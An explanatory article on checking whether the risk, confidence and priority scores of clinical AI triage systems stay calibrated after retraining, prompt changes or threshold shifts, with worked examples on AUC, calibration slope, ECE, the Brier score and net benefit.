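# Validating the confidence scores of clinical AI triage systems after tuning

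## Triage scores and what tuning can change

Clinical AI triage systems rank patients, scans or messages by how urgently a clinician should look at them. Many give each case a score, which staff read as a measure of risk, confidence or priority. Vendors and hospitals keep changing these systems after the first tests by retraining the model, rewording its instructions or moving a cut-off. Validating the score after such a change means checking whether it still tracks clinical accuracy.

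When a 58-year-old man walks into an emergency department with pressure in his chest, a nurse assigns him a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In the United States, the nurse usually uses the Emergency Severity Index. The level largely determines what happens next. According to ACEP Now's *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023), staff see patients at levels 1 and 2 within minutes and often send those at levels 4 and 5 to a separate fast track. Patients at level 3, who make up 50 to 70 percent of the total, face long waits.

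In an invented example, the nurse has a model that estimates the man's chance of needing intensive care and recommends level 2 at 5 percent or above. An estimate of 6 percent would put him near the front of the queue, while 4 percent would place him with the many patients at level 3. The national standard described in *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* allows a wait of up to 10 minutes at the second of its five levels and up to 60 at the third, so a shift of two percentage points in the model's output could add 50 minutes to his wait. Measured waits can differ by nearly as much. *Does Practice Match Protocol?* compared pairs of patients triaged within ten minutes of each other and found a median wait of 33 minutes for the more acute patients and 76 for the less acute.

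### Four settings

Emergency department risk models work much like the one in the example. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to predict three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and hospital admission. The tool recommends level 1 or 2 when the probabilities of the first two are high enough, and uses the probability of admission to sort everyone else into levels 3 to 5. The nurse can overrule it. Across three departments, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent after the tool was introduced. This is a before-and-after comparison, and several of the paper's authors work for the vendor, but it gives an idea of how many patients' triage levels a score can change.

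In radiology, the queue consists of scans. The US FDA's *Product Classification* defines radiology triage software as software that picks out time-sensitive images for early review, and the fuller wording in Innolitics' *Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions* limits the output to triage and notification. One such product, Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, flags scans with suspected findings, but clinicians must still read the full images themselves, according to Innolitics' *K253265* (2025).

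Two radiologists read each mammogram in most European screening programmes, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Programmes can use a score to decide which women need the second reader. In Sweden's MASAI trial, a commercial system scored the mammograms of about 53,000 women from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

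Symptom checkers and chatbots advise the patient directly. Australia's national health line, Healthdirect, uses an AI engine to refer callers and website visitors to a suitable level of care; for its evaluation a nurse also made every triage decision, as The Medical Republic's *AI triage works, sending people to the right care, Healthdirect finds* reports. Someone who types symptoms into a general chatbot at home has no such nurse. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, put 60 written cases to OpenAI's consumer health tool under varied conditions. It under-triaged 52 percent of the emergencies, meaning that it assigned them less urgency than they needed. (Over-triage is the opposite error.)

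### What a score of 0.9 claims

A *triage score* is any number or category that a system outputs to decide whom staff see first, which scan they read first or which message they escalate. There are three kinds, and any of them can appear on a screen as "0.9". A *risk score* is the estimated probability of a clinical event, such as admission to intensive care within 24 hours. A *confidence score* is the estimated probability that the system's own answer is correct. A *priority score* only orders or groups cases and is not a probability.

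| Kind of score | What 0.9 claims about the man with chest pressure | How to test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Of every ten patients with this score, nine will go to intensive care within 24 hours | Follow the patients who scored about 0.9 and count the admissions to intensive care |
| Confidence score | The system answered "level 2", and nine in ten answers at this confidence are right | Compare those answers with a clinical reference standard and count the right ones |
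| Priority score | He goes ahead of a patient who scored 0.8 | Look at whether patients who turned out to be urgent stood ahead of the rest |

Confusing a system's confidence in its answer with the patient's risk can reverse the meaning of a score. If the system is 0.9 confident that a patient does not need intensive care, the patient's risk of needing it is 0.1. A nurse who mistook the 0.9 for that risk would think the patient very likely needed intensive care.

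The priority test can also miss errors, because it checks only the order of patients. Squaring every score in the queue, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.8 becomes 0.64, leaves that order unchanged. But if the scores are read as risks, a patient group once given a 90% chance of admission now has an 81% chance, and at most one of these rates can be correct. Risk and confidence scores therefore also need calibration, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies.

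Products often blur the distinction between kinds of score. Levin and colleagues' tool computes risk scores but shows the nurse a triage level, which is a priority score. In the Swedish system, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10, a 10 sends the mammogram to a second radiologist. It does not give a probability of cancer, though the scale can sound as if it does.

Triage systems often use confidence scores behind the scenes to decide when a case needs a second opinion. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a method in which a language model assesses a lung nodule, and its stated confidence, after correction, determines whether the case goes to a specialist model. Such methods depend on models giving low confidence to their wrong answers, which they don't always do. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked each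 chatbot for an urgency level and a confidence rating on 112 written psychiatric cases. The rating was "high" 95.6 percent of the time, including for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a clinician would have caught none of those 23.

### What counts as tuning

*Tuning* here means any change after a model's first validation that can alter its triage scores. The definition is broad because the effect on patients is the same whichever part of the system changed. It includes refitting, where developers re-estimate a model from newer or local records, and the two kinds of retraining explained later, all of which are projects with a budget and a date. It also includes vendor updates, new prompts and changed thresholds, which can happen without anyone at the hospital noticing.

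Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, came across a very pure case of the vendor update. Delaunay was auditing decision models, a type of language model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers and writes no text. Ollama, the software that ran them, adds a field named "confidence". Suppose the model gives three urgency levels the probabilities 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043. One version of Ollama computed confidence from how spread out the probabilities were, which gives 0.632. A later version rescaled the top probability so that an even three-way split would count as zero:

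(0.896 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.844

The model and its probabilities are the same in both cases, but a hospital that sent every case scoring below 0.8 to a nurse would have sent this one before the update and not after it. Delaunay also points out that neither score is a probability of being correct, although the field's name suggests otherwise.

More often, the update replaces the model itself. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer chatbots from the same families. Between two versions of Gemini Pro, accuracy averaged over the four urgency levels rose by 25 percentage points, while the share of emergencies recognised fell by 3.6 points. Each chatbot was tested on 28 emergency cases, so that fall is a single case. It doesn't show that the newer model is worse at emergencies, but the large gain in average accuracy is no reassurance that it handles them well. In two of the other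 three families, the newer version was slightly less accurate overall.

Small changes to a prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do, can change the model's decisions. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a commercial decision model called Jev was asked, at 135 points in a set of patient cases, whether it had enough information to recommend care. Rewording the first sentence of the question while keeping its meaning changed 17 or 15 of the 135 decisions, depending on the answer format. Sending the identical request twice changed only 2 or 1, so random variation accounts for little of the difference. Prompt changes aren't always so disruptive. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the definitions of the urgency levels from their prompt, the chatbots' recognition of emergencies went from 94.4 to 96.2 percent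 and the general pattern of errors held. A hospital probably can't know beforehand how disruptive an edit will be.

Moving a threshold changes what happens to patients without changing the underlying probabilities. *Development of an emergency department triage tool* reports a model that predicts hospital admission for older adults. When "low risk" meant a probability below 0.1, the group held 18.9 percent of patients and the label was right for 91.2 percent of them. With the threshold at 0.2, the group held 55.4 percent of patients and the label was right for 87.9 percent of them. The label's accuracy fell by only about three points, but the number of patients wrongly labeled low risk rose from about 17 to about 67 in every thousand patients overall.

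Chatbots also have thresholds, although no one sets them explicitly. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the 15 chatbots they tested ranked cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the boundaries between levels. Further training could shift those boundaries without changing any visible setting.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and proxy scorers

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during its initial training. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, more specific collection of examples, such as triage notes paired with the level each patient received. Each example adjusts the weights slightly to make the recorded answer more probable. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) compared several fine-tuning methods on models small enough for a hospital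 to run itself. One was LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. Mistral-7B tuned with LoRA gave the exact triage level in about 66 percent of cases, more than the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without tuning.

That figure counts right answers but doesn't measure whether the model's confidence in them is deserved, which fine-tuning can target separately. Miller's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn't know* describes a project at Washington University in St. Louis that fine-tuned three clinical language models on hospital notes to predict patient risk, then fine-tuned them again so that their stated uncertainty would follow their chance of error.

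In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The model doesn't need a recorded answer to copy. This works best where a computer can check the result. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a mathematical answer with a known solution and program code that has to pass tests. A computer can also check answers to multiple-choice medical questions.

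Advice to a man with chest pressure can't be checked against an answer key. It may be partly correct, or correct except for one dangerous omission. Physicians could grade every answer, but *ConRub-Med* (2026) notes the cost of involving experts in each case, and training requires many grades. Developers therefore use a *proxy scorer*, which is an automatic judge, reward model, checker or substitute label that stands in for clinical accuracy during tuning.

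The medical model in *Baichuan-M3* (2026) learned from a proxy scorer of this type. Developers write separate criteria for judging a response, each with a weight between −10 and 10. A second language model decides, yes or no, whether the response meets each criterion, and the weighted decisions are combined into one reward. In a hypothetical case, telling the man to call an ambulance might earn 8 points, asking when the pain began might earn 3, and suggesting that he wait and take an antacid might lose 6. A response that does only the first two earns 11 points before any rescaling. During training, the model gets feedback only from the combined reward, not directly from patients or cardiologists.

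The quality of this stand-in depends on the judge and the information available to it. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026), a judge model scores each attempt against the plan that the patient's oncologist recorded, though the paper acknowledges that other plans may also be defensible. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, cites documented disagreement between language-model judges and clinicians.

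A further difficulty with triage scores is that a reward for good answers need not involve the stated confidence. If a developer rewards only the answers, they may improve while the confidence scores become better or worse calibrated. Some developers do train the confidence as well. According to You and colleagues, Jev's maker describes its method as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, aimed at both the probabilities and the choice.

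### What the first validation still proves

A hospital that tests its triage model properly before using it is already ahead of much of the field. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage and found that models in four emergency department studies ranked patients well, scoring a patient who deteriorated or needed critical care above one who did not about 87 percent of the time. The review also found weaknesses in calibration reporting and in validation at outside hospitals.

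Then the vendor ships a new version. The hospital now has a good study of a score it no longer uses, and it may not be able to run the two versions side by side. When Weilnhammer and colleagues set out to repeat a handful of failed trials less than five months after the originals, two of their 15 chatbots were no longer available through the service they had used. The screen in the emergency department still shows 0.9 next to the man's name, but the model behind that score has been tuned since the score was validated. What evidence would show that 0.9 still means the same thing as it did in the validation study?

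## Calibration and how it differs from ranking

Counting admissions again after tuning, among the patients who score 0.9, tests calibration. Published evaluations more often lead with the AUC, which tests whether the scores rank patients correctly (discrimination). *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites several systematic reviews which found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. That is a particular problem after tuning, which can change every score while keeping the order the same, as squaring the scores does.

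In a hypothetical example, an emergency department tests a model that scores each patient's risk of admission to intensive care within 24 hours. The model scores 1,000 arrivals and sorts them into three groups. The vendor then tunes the model, and the department scores the same 1,000 people again.

| Group | Patients | Went to intensive care | Observed rate | Score before tuning | Score after tuning |
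|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 16 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Middle | 150 | 15 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| High | 50 | 20 | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The department escalates anyone who scores 15 percent or more to a senior doctor. Tuning raised the number of escalated patients from 50 to 200 because everyone in the middle group now meets that threshold, though the patients are no sicker than before. The old scores added up to 51 expected admissions, exactly the number that occurred, while the new ones add up to 78.

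### Why the AUC doesn't move

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Here 51 patients went to intensive care and 949 did not, which makes 51 × 949 = 48,399 pairs. In 30,140 of those pairs the patient who went to intensive care has the higher score. In another 15,169 the two patients are tied, and a tie counts as half:

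(30,140 + 15,169 / 2) / 48,399 = 0.78

Tuning kept the three groups in the same order, so every pair is ranked as before and the AUC is still 0.78. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If someone divided all of its probabilities by 100, the AUC would not change, but surgeons who followed the scores would advise even women at very high risk against advanced surgery.

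A fall in the AUC after an update would still matter, because it would mean the model had become worse at telling patients apart. Adjusting the scores without changing their order can't repair that.

### Four levels of calibration

Statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before, and a score can pass one and fail the next.

*Mean calibration* requires only that the average score match the overall event rate. The quickest check is the ratio of observed to expected events, or O:E. In the example it is 51/51 = 1 before tuning and 51/78 = 0.65 after, and a ratio below 1 means that the scores overstate risk. The *calibration intercept* puts the same error on the scale of log-odds. If p is the model's score and logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the analyst fits

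logit(chance of the event) = a + logit(p)

to the patients' outcomes, and a is the intercept. Its target is 0, and negative values mean that the scores are too high. The tuned model's intercept is −0.80, so the best single correction would multiply every patient's odds by about 0.45. Applied to the low group, though, that correction would make things worse. Their score is already half what it should be, and it would drop from 1 percent to about 0.45. Mean calibration can't reveal a problem like this, because errors in different groups cancel.

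*Weak calibration* also requires the scores to have the right spread. The analyst adds a second quantity to the equation:

logit(chance of the event) = a + b × logit(p)

Here b is the *calibration slope*, with a target of 1. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk. A slope above 1 means that the scores are too close together. The tuned model has a slope of 0.58. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a real model with a similar slope, developed at 18 European and American centres for obstructive coronary artery disease in patients with stable chest pain. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its slope was 0.63 and its intercept −1.04, so its estimates were too high overall and too spread out.

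Under *moderate calibration*, 10 in 100 patients with a score of 10 percent have the event, and likewise for every other score. This is what most people mean when they call a score calibrated. The *calibration curve*, also called a reliability diagram, shows whether this holds by plotting the observed event rate against the score. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. In the example, the tuned model's low group would sit just above the diagonal, and its middle and high groups well below it.

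According to the same 2019 paper, an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee a good curve. A small change to the example shows why. Keep the original scores of 2, 10 and 40 percent, but suppose that 20, 7 and 24 patients from the three groups went to intensive care. The total is still 51, so the intercept is 0, and the slope is 1.00. Yet the middle group's observed rate is 4.7 percent, less than half the 10 percent shown on the screen, and the high group's is 48 percent instead of 40. A curve would reveal both errors if the test included enough patients. One suggested minimum is 200 with the event and 200 without.

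*Strong calibration* means that the score is right for every combination of the model's inputs. Suppose the 150 patients in the original middle group are 75 people over 70, of whom 12 go to intensive care, and 75 younger people, of whom 3 do. The score of 10 percent matches the rate for the whole group, but the rate is 16 percent among the older patients and 4 percent among the younger ones. With a threshold of 15 percent, the older patients should have been escalated. No real model achieves strong calibration, and the 2019 paper calls it a utopic goal. A hospital can instead draw separate curves for the subgroups it worries about, as the 2024 paper does for ADNEX by menopausal status.

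### What ECE and the Brier score miss

Developers, and especially those who work on language models, often want one number in place of a curve. The usual choice is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The analyst sorts the patients into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

ECE = sum over bins of (patients in bin / all patients) × |observed rate − average score|

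For the tuned model, with one bin per group, this gives

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.043

The average error is about four points, but the scores of the most urgent group are wrong by 40 points. That group adds only 0.020 to the total because it holds 5 percent of the patients. The sickest patients in a triage queue are usually a small minority, so an average over everyone mostly reflects patients at low risk. ECE also discards the direction of each error, so it would still be 0.043 if the tuned model had given the high group a score of zero.

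The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With two bins divided at 50 percent, the low and middle groups share a bin, the understated risk of one offsets the overstated risk of the other, and the ECE drops to 0.027. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this kind of concealment. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) adds that a fixed set of bins gives a lower bound on the true error, and that no default choice of bins is best in every case. Two vendors can therefore correctly report different ECEs for the same scores.

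Very fine bins cause a different problem, because a tiny change in the scores can greatly change the ECE. A clinical version of an example in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) has two equally common kinds of patient, one that always has the event and one that never does. A model that gives everyone a score of 50 percent has an ECE of zero. If an update changes the scores to 50.1 percent for the first kind and 49.9 percent for the second, the model becomes slightly better, but its exact ECE jumps to 0.499. The *integrated calibration index* (ICI) avoids bins by measuring the average distance from a smoothed calibration curve, though its value depends on how the analyst does the smoothing.

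The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each patient's score and outcome, where the outcome y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and tuning raises the score from 0.041 to 0.051 in the example. A model that gave all 1,000 arrivals the same 5.1 percent would score 0.048, so the tuned model does worse on this measure than one that doesn't distinguish between patients, even though tuning left its ranking intact. This can happen to real systems. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) tested models that predict eight diseases, and their raw Brier scores were worse than those of a constant prediction on both of its datasets. Adjusting the predictions using a separate set of patients reduced the errors.

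Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a *proper* measure, which means that no wrong set of probabilities can score better on average than the correct one. Its weakness is that it combines calibration and discrimination in one number. *A General Mixture Loss Function to Optimize a Personalized Predictive Model* (2026) describes a way to separate them. In the example, the whole increase from 0.041 to 0.051 comes from calibration, but a reader couldn't tell that from the two scores alone. A low score also means little when the event is rare, since a model that gave every arrival a risk of zero would score 0.051 too.

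Older medical papers often report the *Hosmer–Lemeshow test* instead. It divides patients into groups by predicted risk, typically ten, compares observed with expected events in each group, and produces a p-value for the hypothesis that the model is calibrated. Both Van Calster papers advise against it. The grouping is artificial, and the p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the errors. It also depends heavily on the number of patients. For the tuned model, the test gives a p-value far below 0.001 with 1,000 arrivals. With 100 arrivals in the same proportions, the p-value is about 0.08, which many authors would report as no evidence of miscalibration, although the high group's scores are still wrong by 40 points. Conversely, if a million patients had a score of 10 percent and 10.2 percent of them had the event, the test would reject the model over an error too small to matter to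 clinicians.

### Calibrated and useless

The model that gives every patient a 5.1 percent risk passes most of these tests. It is calibrated in the moderate sense, because 5.1 percent of those patients go to intensive care. But it is useless for triage, because it leaves the queue in order of arrival.

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning | Everyone gets 5.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
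| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.58 | Undefined (no spread) |
| ECE | 0 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Escalated at 15% | 50 | 200 | 0 |

The model in the left-hand column ties with the tuned model on AUC and with the constant model on ECE. Only the Brier score ranks it first, and that score alone does not show why the other two models are worse.

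*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the same loophole in ECE, which a model can optimise by always predicting the observed frequencies. This makes ECE misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. All the measures above also apply to confidence scores, with "the system's answer was correct" as the event, and the loophole remains. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a language model which always reports 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. A hospital could not use such a score to identify doubtful cases and send them to a nurse.

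The same authors checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe the review as an illustration rather than a full survey. Still, a hospital that builds a triage tool on one of these models should expect to measure calibration itself.

### Priority scores have no calibration to test

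Suppose the department's screen shows "routine", "soon" and "urgent" for the three groups instead of percentages. The AUC is still 0.78, but there is no stated probability to compare with the observed rate, so ECE, the Brier score and the calibration slope don't apply. Someone could assign a number to each category and calculate these measures anyway, but the results would depend on the numbers chosen.

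A validator can instead check two figures. The first is the event rate in each category, which should rise with urgency and stay roughly where it was before tuning. In the example, the rates are 2, 10 and 40 percent. The second is the number of emergencies in the lowest category, which can be high even when the rate is low. The "routine" category has a rate of only 2 percent, but it is so large that it includes 16 of the 51 patients (31 percent) who went to intensive care.

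A department needs to track both the event rate among patients labelled routine and the share of emergencies labelled routine, because one can change little while the other changes a lot. Imagine an update that moves 100 patients from "soon" to "routine", including five who later go to intensive care. The AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.76, and the event rate among routine patients rises from 2.0 to 2.3 percent. Both changes are small, but the number of emergencies labelled routine rises from 16 to 21, and those 21 are 41 percent of all emergencies.

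NEWS2, an early-warning score that hospitals calculate from vital signs, ranks patients by priority, but its points aren't probabilities. *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction* (Kyung, Suh and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a prediction app in an emergency department and therefore gave no Brier score for NEWS2. The paper did report results at a cut-off. A NEWS2 score of 5 or more identified 92.1 percent of the patients who died within 24 hours, while 15 of the 189 who died scored below 5.

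### QRISK2 and Framingham

In a well-known case from heart disease prevention in Britain, two models ranked patients similarly but had very different consequences. Doctors had used a version of the American Framingham equation, adapted by the guideline body NICE, to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A risk of 20 percent or more made a patient a candidate for treatment. QRISK2 was a newer model built on British records. Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, tested both models on about two million patients with no previous diagnosis of cardiovascular disease, from 364 general practices.

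QRISK2 and Framingham had similar AUCs for men aged 35 to 74 (0.771 and 0.750), but at the 20 percent threshold QRISK2 selected 110 men in every 1,000 and Framingham selected 206. Framingham overstated men's risk by about five percentage points at almost every age, so many men with a true risk near 15 percent were placed above the threshold.

Framingham's longer list included more of the men who later had a cardiovascular event, 27 out of 54 compared with 18 for QRISK2. But Collins and Altman also report that with a threshold of 15 percent, QRISK2 selected 191 men and also included 27 of those who had an event. Most of the difference between the two models at 20 percent therefore arose because a score of 20 percent stood for a different level of risk in each. A doctor who wanted to treat more men could have openly lowered the QRISK2 threshold, knowing what risk the new threshold stood for.

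*Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales*, an earlier study by QRISK2's developers, found the same fault by following the patients whom the models classified differently. Framingham classified 112,156 patients as high risk, and QRISK2 would have placed 46,094 of them below the threshold. The observed ten-year risk in that group was 16.6 percent, which was below the threshold, so QRISK2 classified the group correctly.

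The comparison of QRISK2 and Framingham shows that a small difference in AUC can go with a nearly twofold difference in how many people a threshold selects. People often cite it as proof that a well-calibrated model can beat one that ranks better. That claim is right, as the table of the 1,000 arrivals shows, but this case doesn't support it, because QRISK2 also ranked patients slightly better within each sex, by about 0.02 in AUC. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) give Framingham's AUC as 0.776 and QRISK2's as 0.771, but in Collins and Altman's results the first is Framingham's figure for women and the second is QRISK2's for men.

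### MEDI-AI

Kyung and colleagues' study shows a more extreme contrast in a setting closer to triage. MEDI-AI is an iPhone app that reads photographs of a patient's electrocardiogram and vital-sign monitor and estimates the patient's 24-hour risks of death and of unplanned admission to intensive care. The team developed the app further on 3,000 visits from 2024, then evaluated its stored scores on 2,000 visits made to one South Korean hospital in 2025.

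The ranking was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 0.9994 for death and 0.9982 for intensive care. But the probabilities were poorly calibrated. They added up to about 276 expected deaths, while 189 patients died. The calibration slopes were 5.62 and 6.09, which means the scores were far too close together. The tuned model had the opposite problem, as its slope of 0.58 shows that its scores were too spread out.

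The effect on the workload would have been large. A cut-off at the 200 highest scores would have included 186 of the 189 patients who died. The app's threshold was a probability of 10 percent, and 690 patients scored above it, including all 189 who died and 501 who survived the 24 hours.

Fitting the calibration slope changes the intercept, so two different numbers are called the intercept. In the paper, the intercept for deaths is −0.60 when the slope is fixed at 1 and 2.88 when the slope is fitted too. Only the first measures overall bias, and it correctly shows that the app overstated risk. A reader who mistook 2.88 for that measure would conclude that the app understated risk.

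The near-perfect AUC may be misleadingly high. The records don't show when staff took each measurement, so some readings may date from after a patient had begun to deteriorate or after the decision to transfer them. The app may therefore have partly recognised patients who were already critically ill. Kyung and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the raw probabilities are unfit for bedside use. They also tested the app's separate triage categories, which performed badly. Of the 370 patients whom a panel of emergency physicians judged critical, the app placed only 92 in the critical category.

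### The dispute over what to report

Researchers agree that a report needs more than one performance measure but disagree about which to include. The most detailed recommendations come from STRATOS, an initiative that writes guidance on statistical methods, in a 2024 paper by Van Calster and colleagues. The latest published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* and assesses 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be proper, meaning that the correct probabilities get the best expected result. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or fully account for how serious each kind of mistake is. Seventeen measures meet both requirements, fourteen meet one, and the F1 score meets neither.

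F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged patients who have the event, with *recall*, the share of patients with the event whom the model flags. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline, calls F1 and the related Matthews correlation coefficient particularly important for imbalanced data, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. *Presenting artificial intelligence, deep learning, and machine learning studies to clinicians* prefers both measures to the AUC once a system is in use, because the AUC could overestimate the system's performance. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) makes a similar case for the area under the precision–recall curve, but also reports the ICI and the Brier score.

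Their worry is reasonable, because when an event is rare, a model can rank patients very well and still produce mostly false alarms. MEDI-AI had an AUC of 0.9994, but only 27 percent of the patients it flagged as likely to die did so. The STRATOS authors accept that the AUC is an incomplete measure and that no AUC value by itself makes a model useful, but they object to the replacements. F1 ignores the patients whom the model correctly did not flag, and in medicine there is usually some value in sparing someone an unnecessary intervention.

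F1 can also improve when scores become wrong. With the original, correct scores for the 1,000 arrivals, a department that would rather review many patients than miss one might escalate at 5 percent. It would escalate 200 people, 35 of whom go to intensive care, and F1 would be 0.28. If a faulty update then lowers the middle group's score from 10 to 4 percent, the department escalates only 50 people and misses 15 more of the patients who need intensive care, yet F1 rises to 0.40 and plain accuracy rises from 82 to 94 percent. The STRATOS paper reports a similar pattern in real data. When ADNEX's probabilities were corrected for a group of 894 women, every strictly proper measure improved, but most of the summary measures of classification, a family that includes accuracy and F1, became markedly worse.

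What the guidance recommends for this purpose is *net benefit*, which counts true and false alarms and weighs them by the threshold t that the department has chosen:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 15 percent implies that the department will accept up to 85/15, or about 5.7, needless escalations for each justified one. At that threshold, the net benefit is 0.0147 before tuning, equivalent to about 15 justified escalations per 1,000 arrivals with no false alarms, and 0.0059 after tuning. The tuned model finds 15 more of the patients bound for intensive care but adds 135 needless reviews, or nine for each additional patient found, which exceeds the department's limit of 5.7. If the department used a 50 percent threshold for a more drastic step, the tuned model's net benefit would be −0.010, and taking that step for no one would be better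 than following the model.

Net benefit requires a defined action and a defensible threshold. Kyung and colleagues did not calculate it because they had neither an independently validated threshold nor validated probabilities. The guidance also does not cover tasks such as finding lesions on a scan, where it is unclear what would count as a true negative. This exception matters for radiology triage, but not for software that flags whole scans.

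STRATOS considers four items essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of how the scores are distributed among patients with and without the event. It considers strictly proper overall measures, such as the Brier score, more useful for comparing two versions of a model, and it warns against comparing results from different groups of patients. A hospital therefore can't compare its own AUC for the old version with a vendor's AUC for the new version measured at another hospital, because both versions have to score the same patients.

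## What counts as clinical accuracy

Besides scoring the same patients with both versions, a validator must decide what the scores should match. This is the *reference standard*, the outcome or judgement that the validator takes as clinical truth. The outcome y in the Brier score and the observed rate in a calibration curve both come from it.

Suppose a model gives the man with chest pressure a 90 percent chance of belonging at level 1 or 2. The nurse put him at level 3, and he went home the next day without needing intensive care. Three physicians who later read a summary of his case agreed on level 2, and the hospital's previous model had also recommended level 2. y is 0 if the validator uses the nurse's level or the later outcome, and 1 if the validator uses the physicians' level or the previous model's, so the same score can look badly wrong or good.

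| Reference standard | Main error it carries | Effect on a validation |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome, such as death or intensive care | Leaves out urgent needs that end well, and includes patients who worsened unexpectedly after triage | Some justified high scores look like false alarms, and some reasonable low scores look like misses |
| Level a nurse assigned | The nurse's own under-triage and over-triage | A model that repeats the nurses' errors looks right, and one that corrects them looks wrong |
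| Expert consensus on written cases | Assumptions the experts share, and cases tidier than real patients | Usually flatters the system, though a disputed label can create errors |
| Agreement with an existing algorithm | The algorithm's mistakes, including bugs | Copying looks like accuracy, and improvement looks like error |

### What happened to the patient

A death is hard to dispute, but few patients die or go to intensive care, and a patient can be urgent without doing either. Someone with a dislocated shoulder needs help soon but almost certainly won't go to intensive care. If scores were tested only against intensive care admission, a high score for that person would count as a mistake.

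Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, built a broader outcome standard from hospital records. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses sorted treatments into tiers by how sick a patient must be to need them. The top tier covers life-saving steps within an hour of arrival, such as ventilation, and the next includes the same steps taken later. Under the study's rule, a level 3 patient who received anything from those two tiers was under-triaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two types of resource, such as blood tests or scans, was over-triaged. When pairs of clinicians checked the rule on 200 records, agreement was 96 percent.

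Applying the rule means judging nurses with hindsight. If a patient with a sudden, severe headache gets level 2, has one clean scan and goes home, that counts as over-triage, although the nurse had good reason to worry. Prompt treatment can also prevent the event that would have shown the patient was urgent. But marking a patient as urgent can also make the level look justified, because doctors may then order more tests, and two types of test are enough. The records contain very little about pain, confusion or distress.

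### How often nurses mis-triage

Sax and colleagues applied their rule to 5.3 million adult visits at 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Nurses mis-triaged 32.2 percent of the visits, over-triaging 28.9 percent and under-triaging 3.3 percent. The under-triage rate is low mainly because few patients are critically ill. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9 percent of patients who needed a treatment from the top two tiers.

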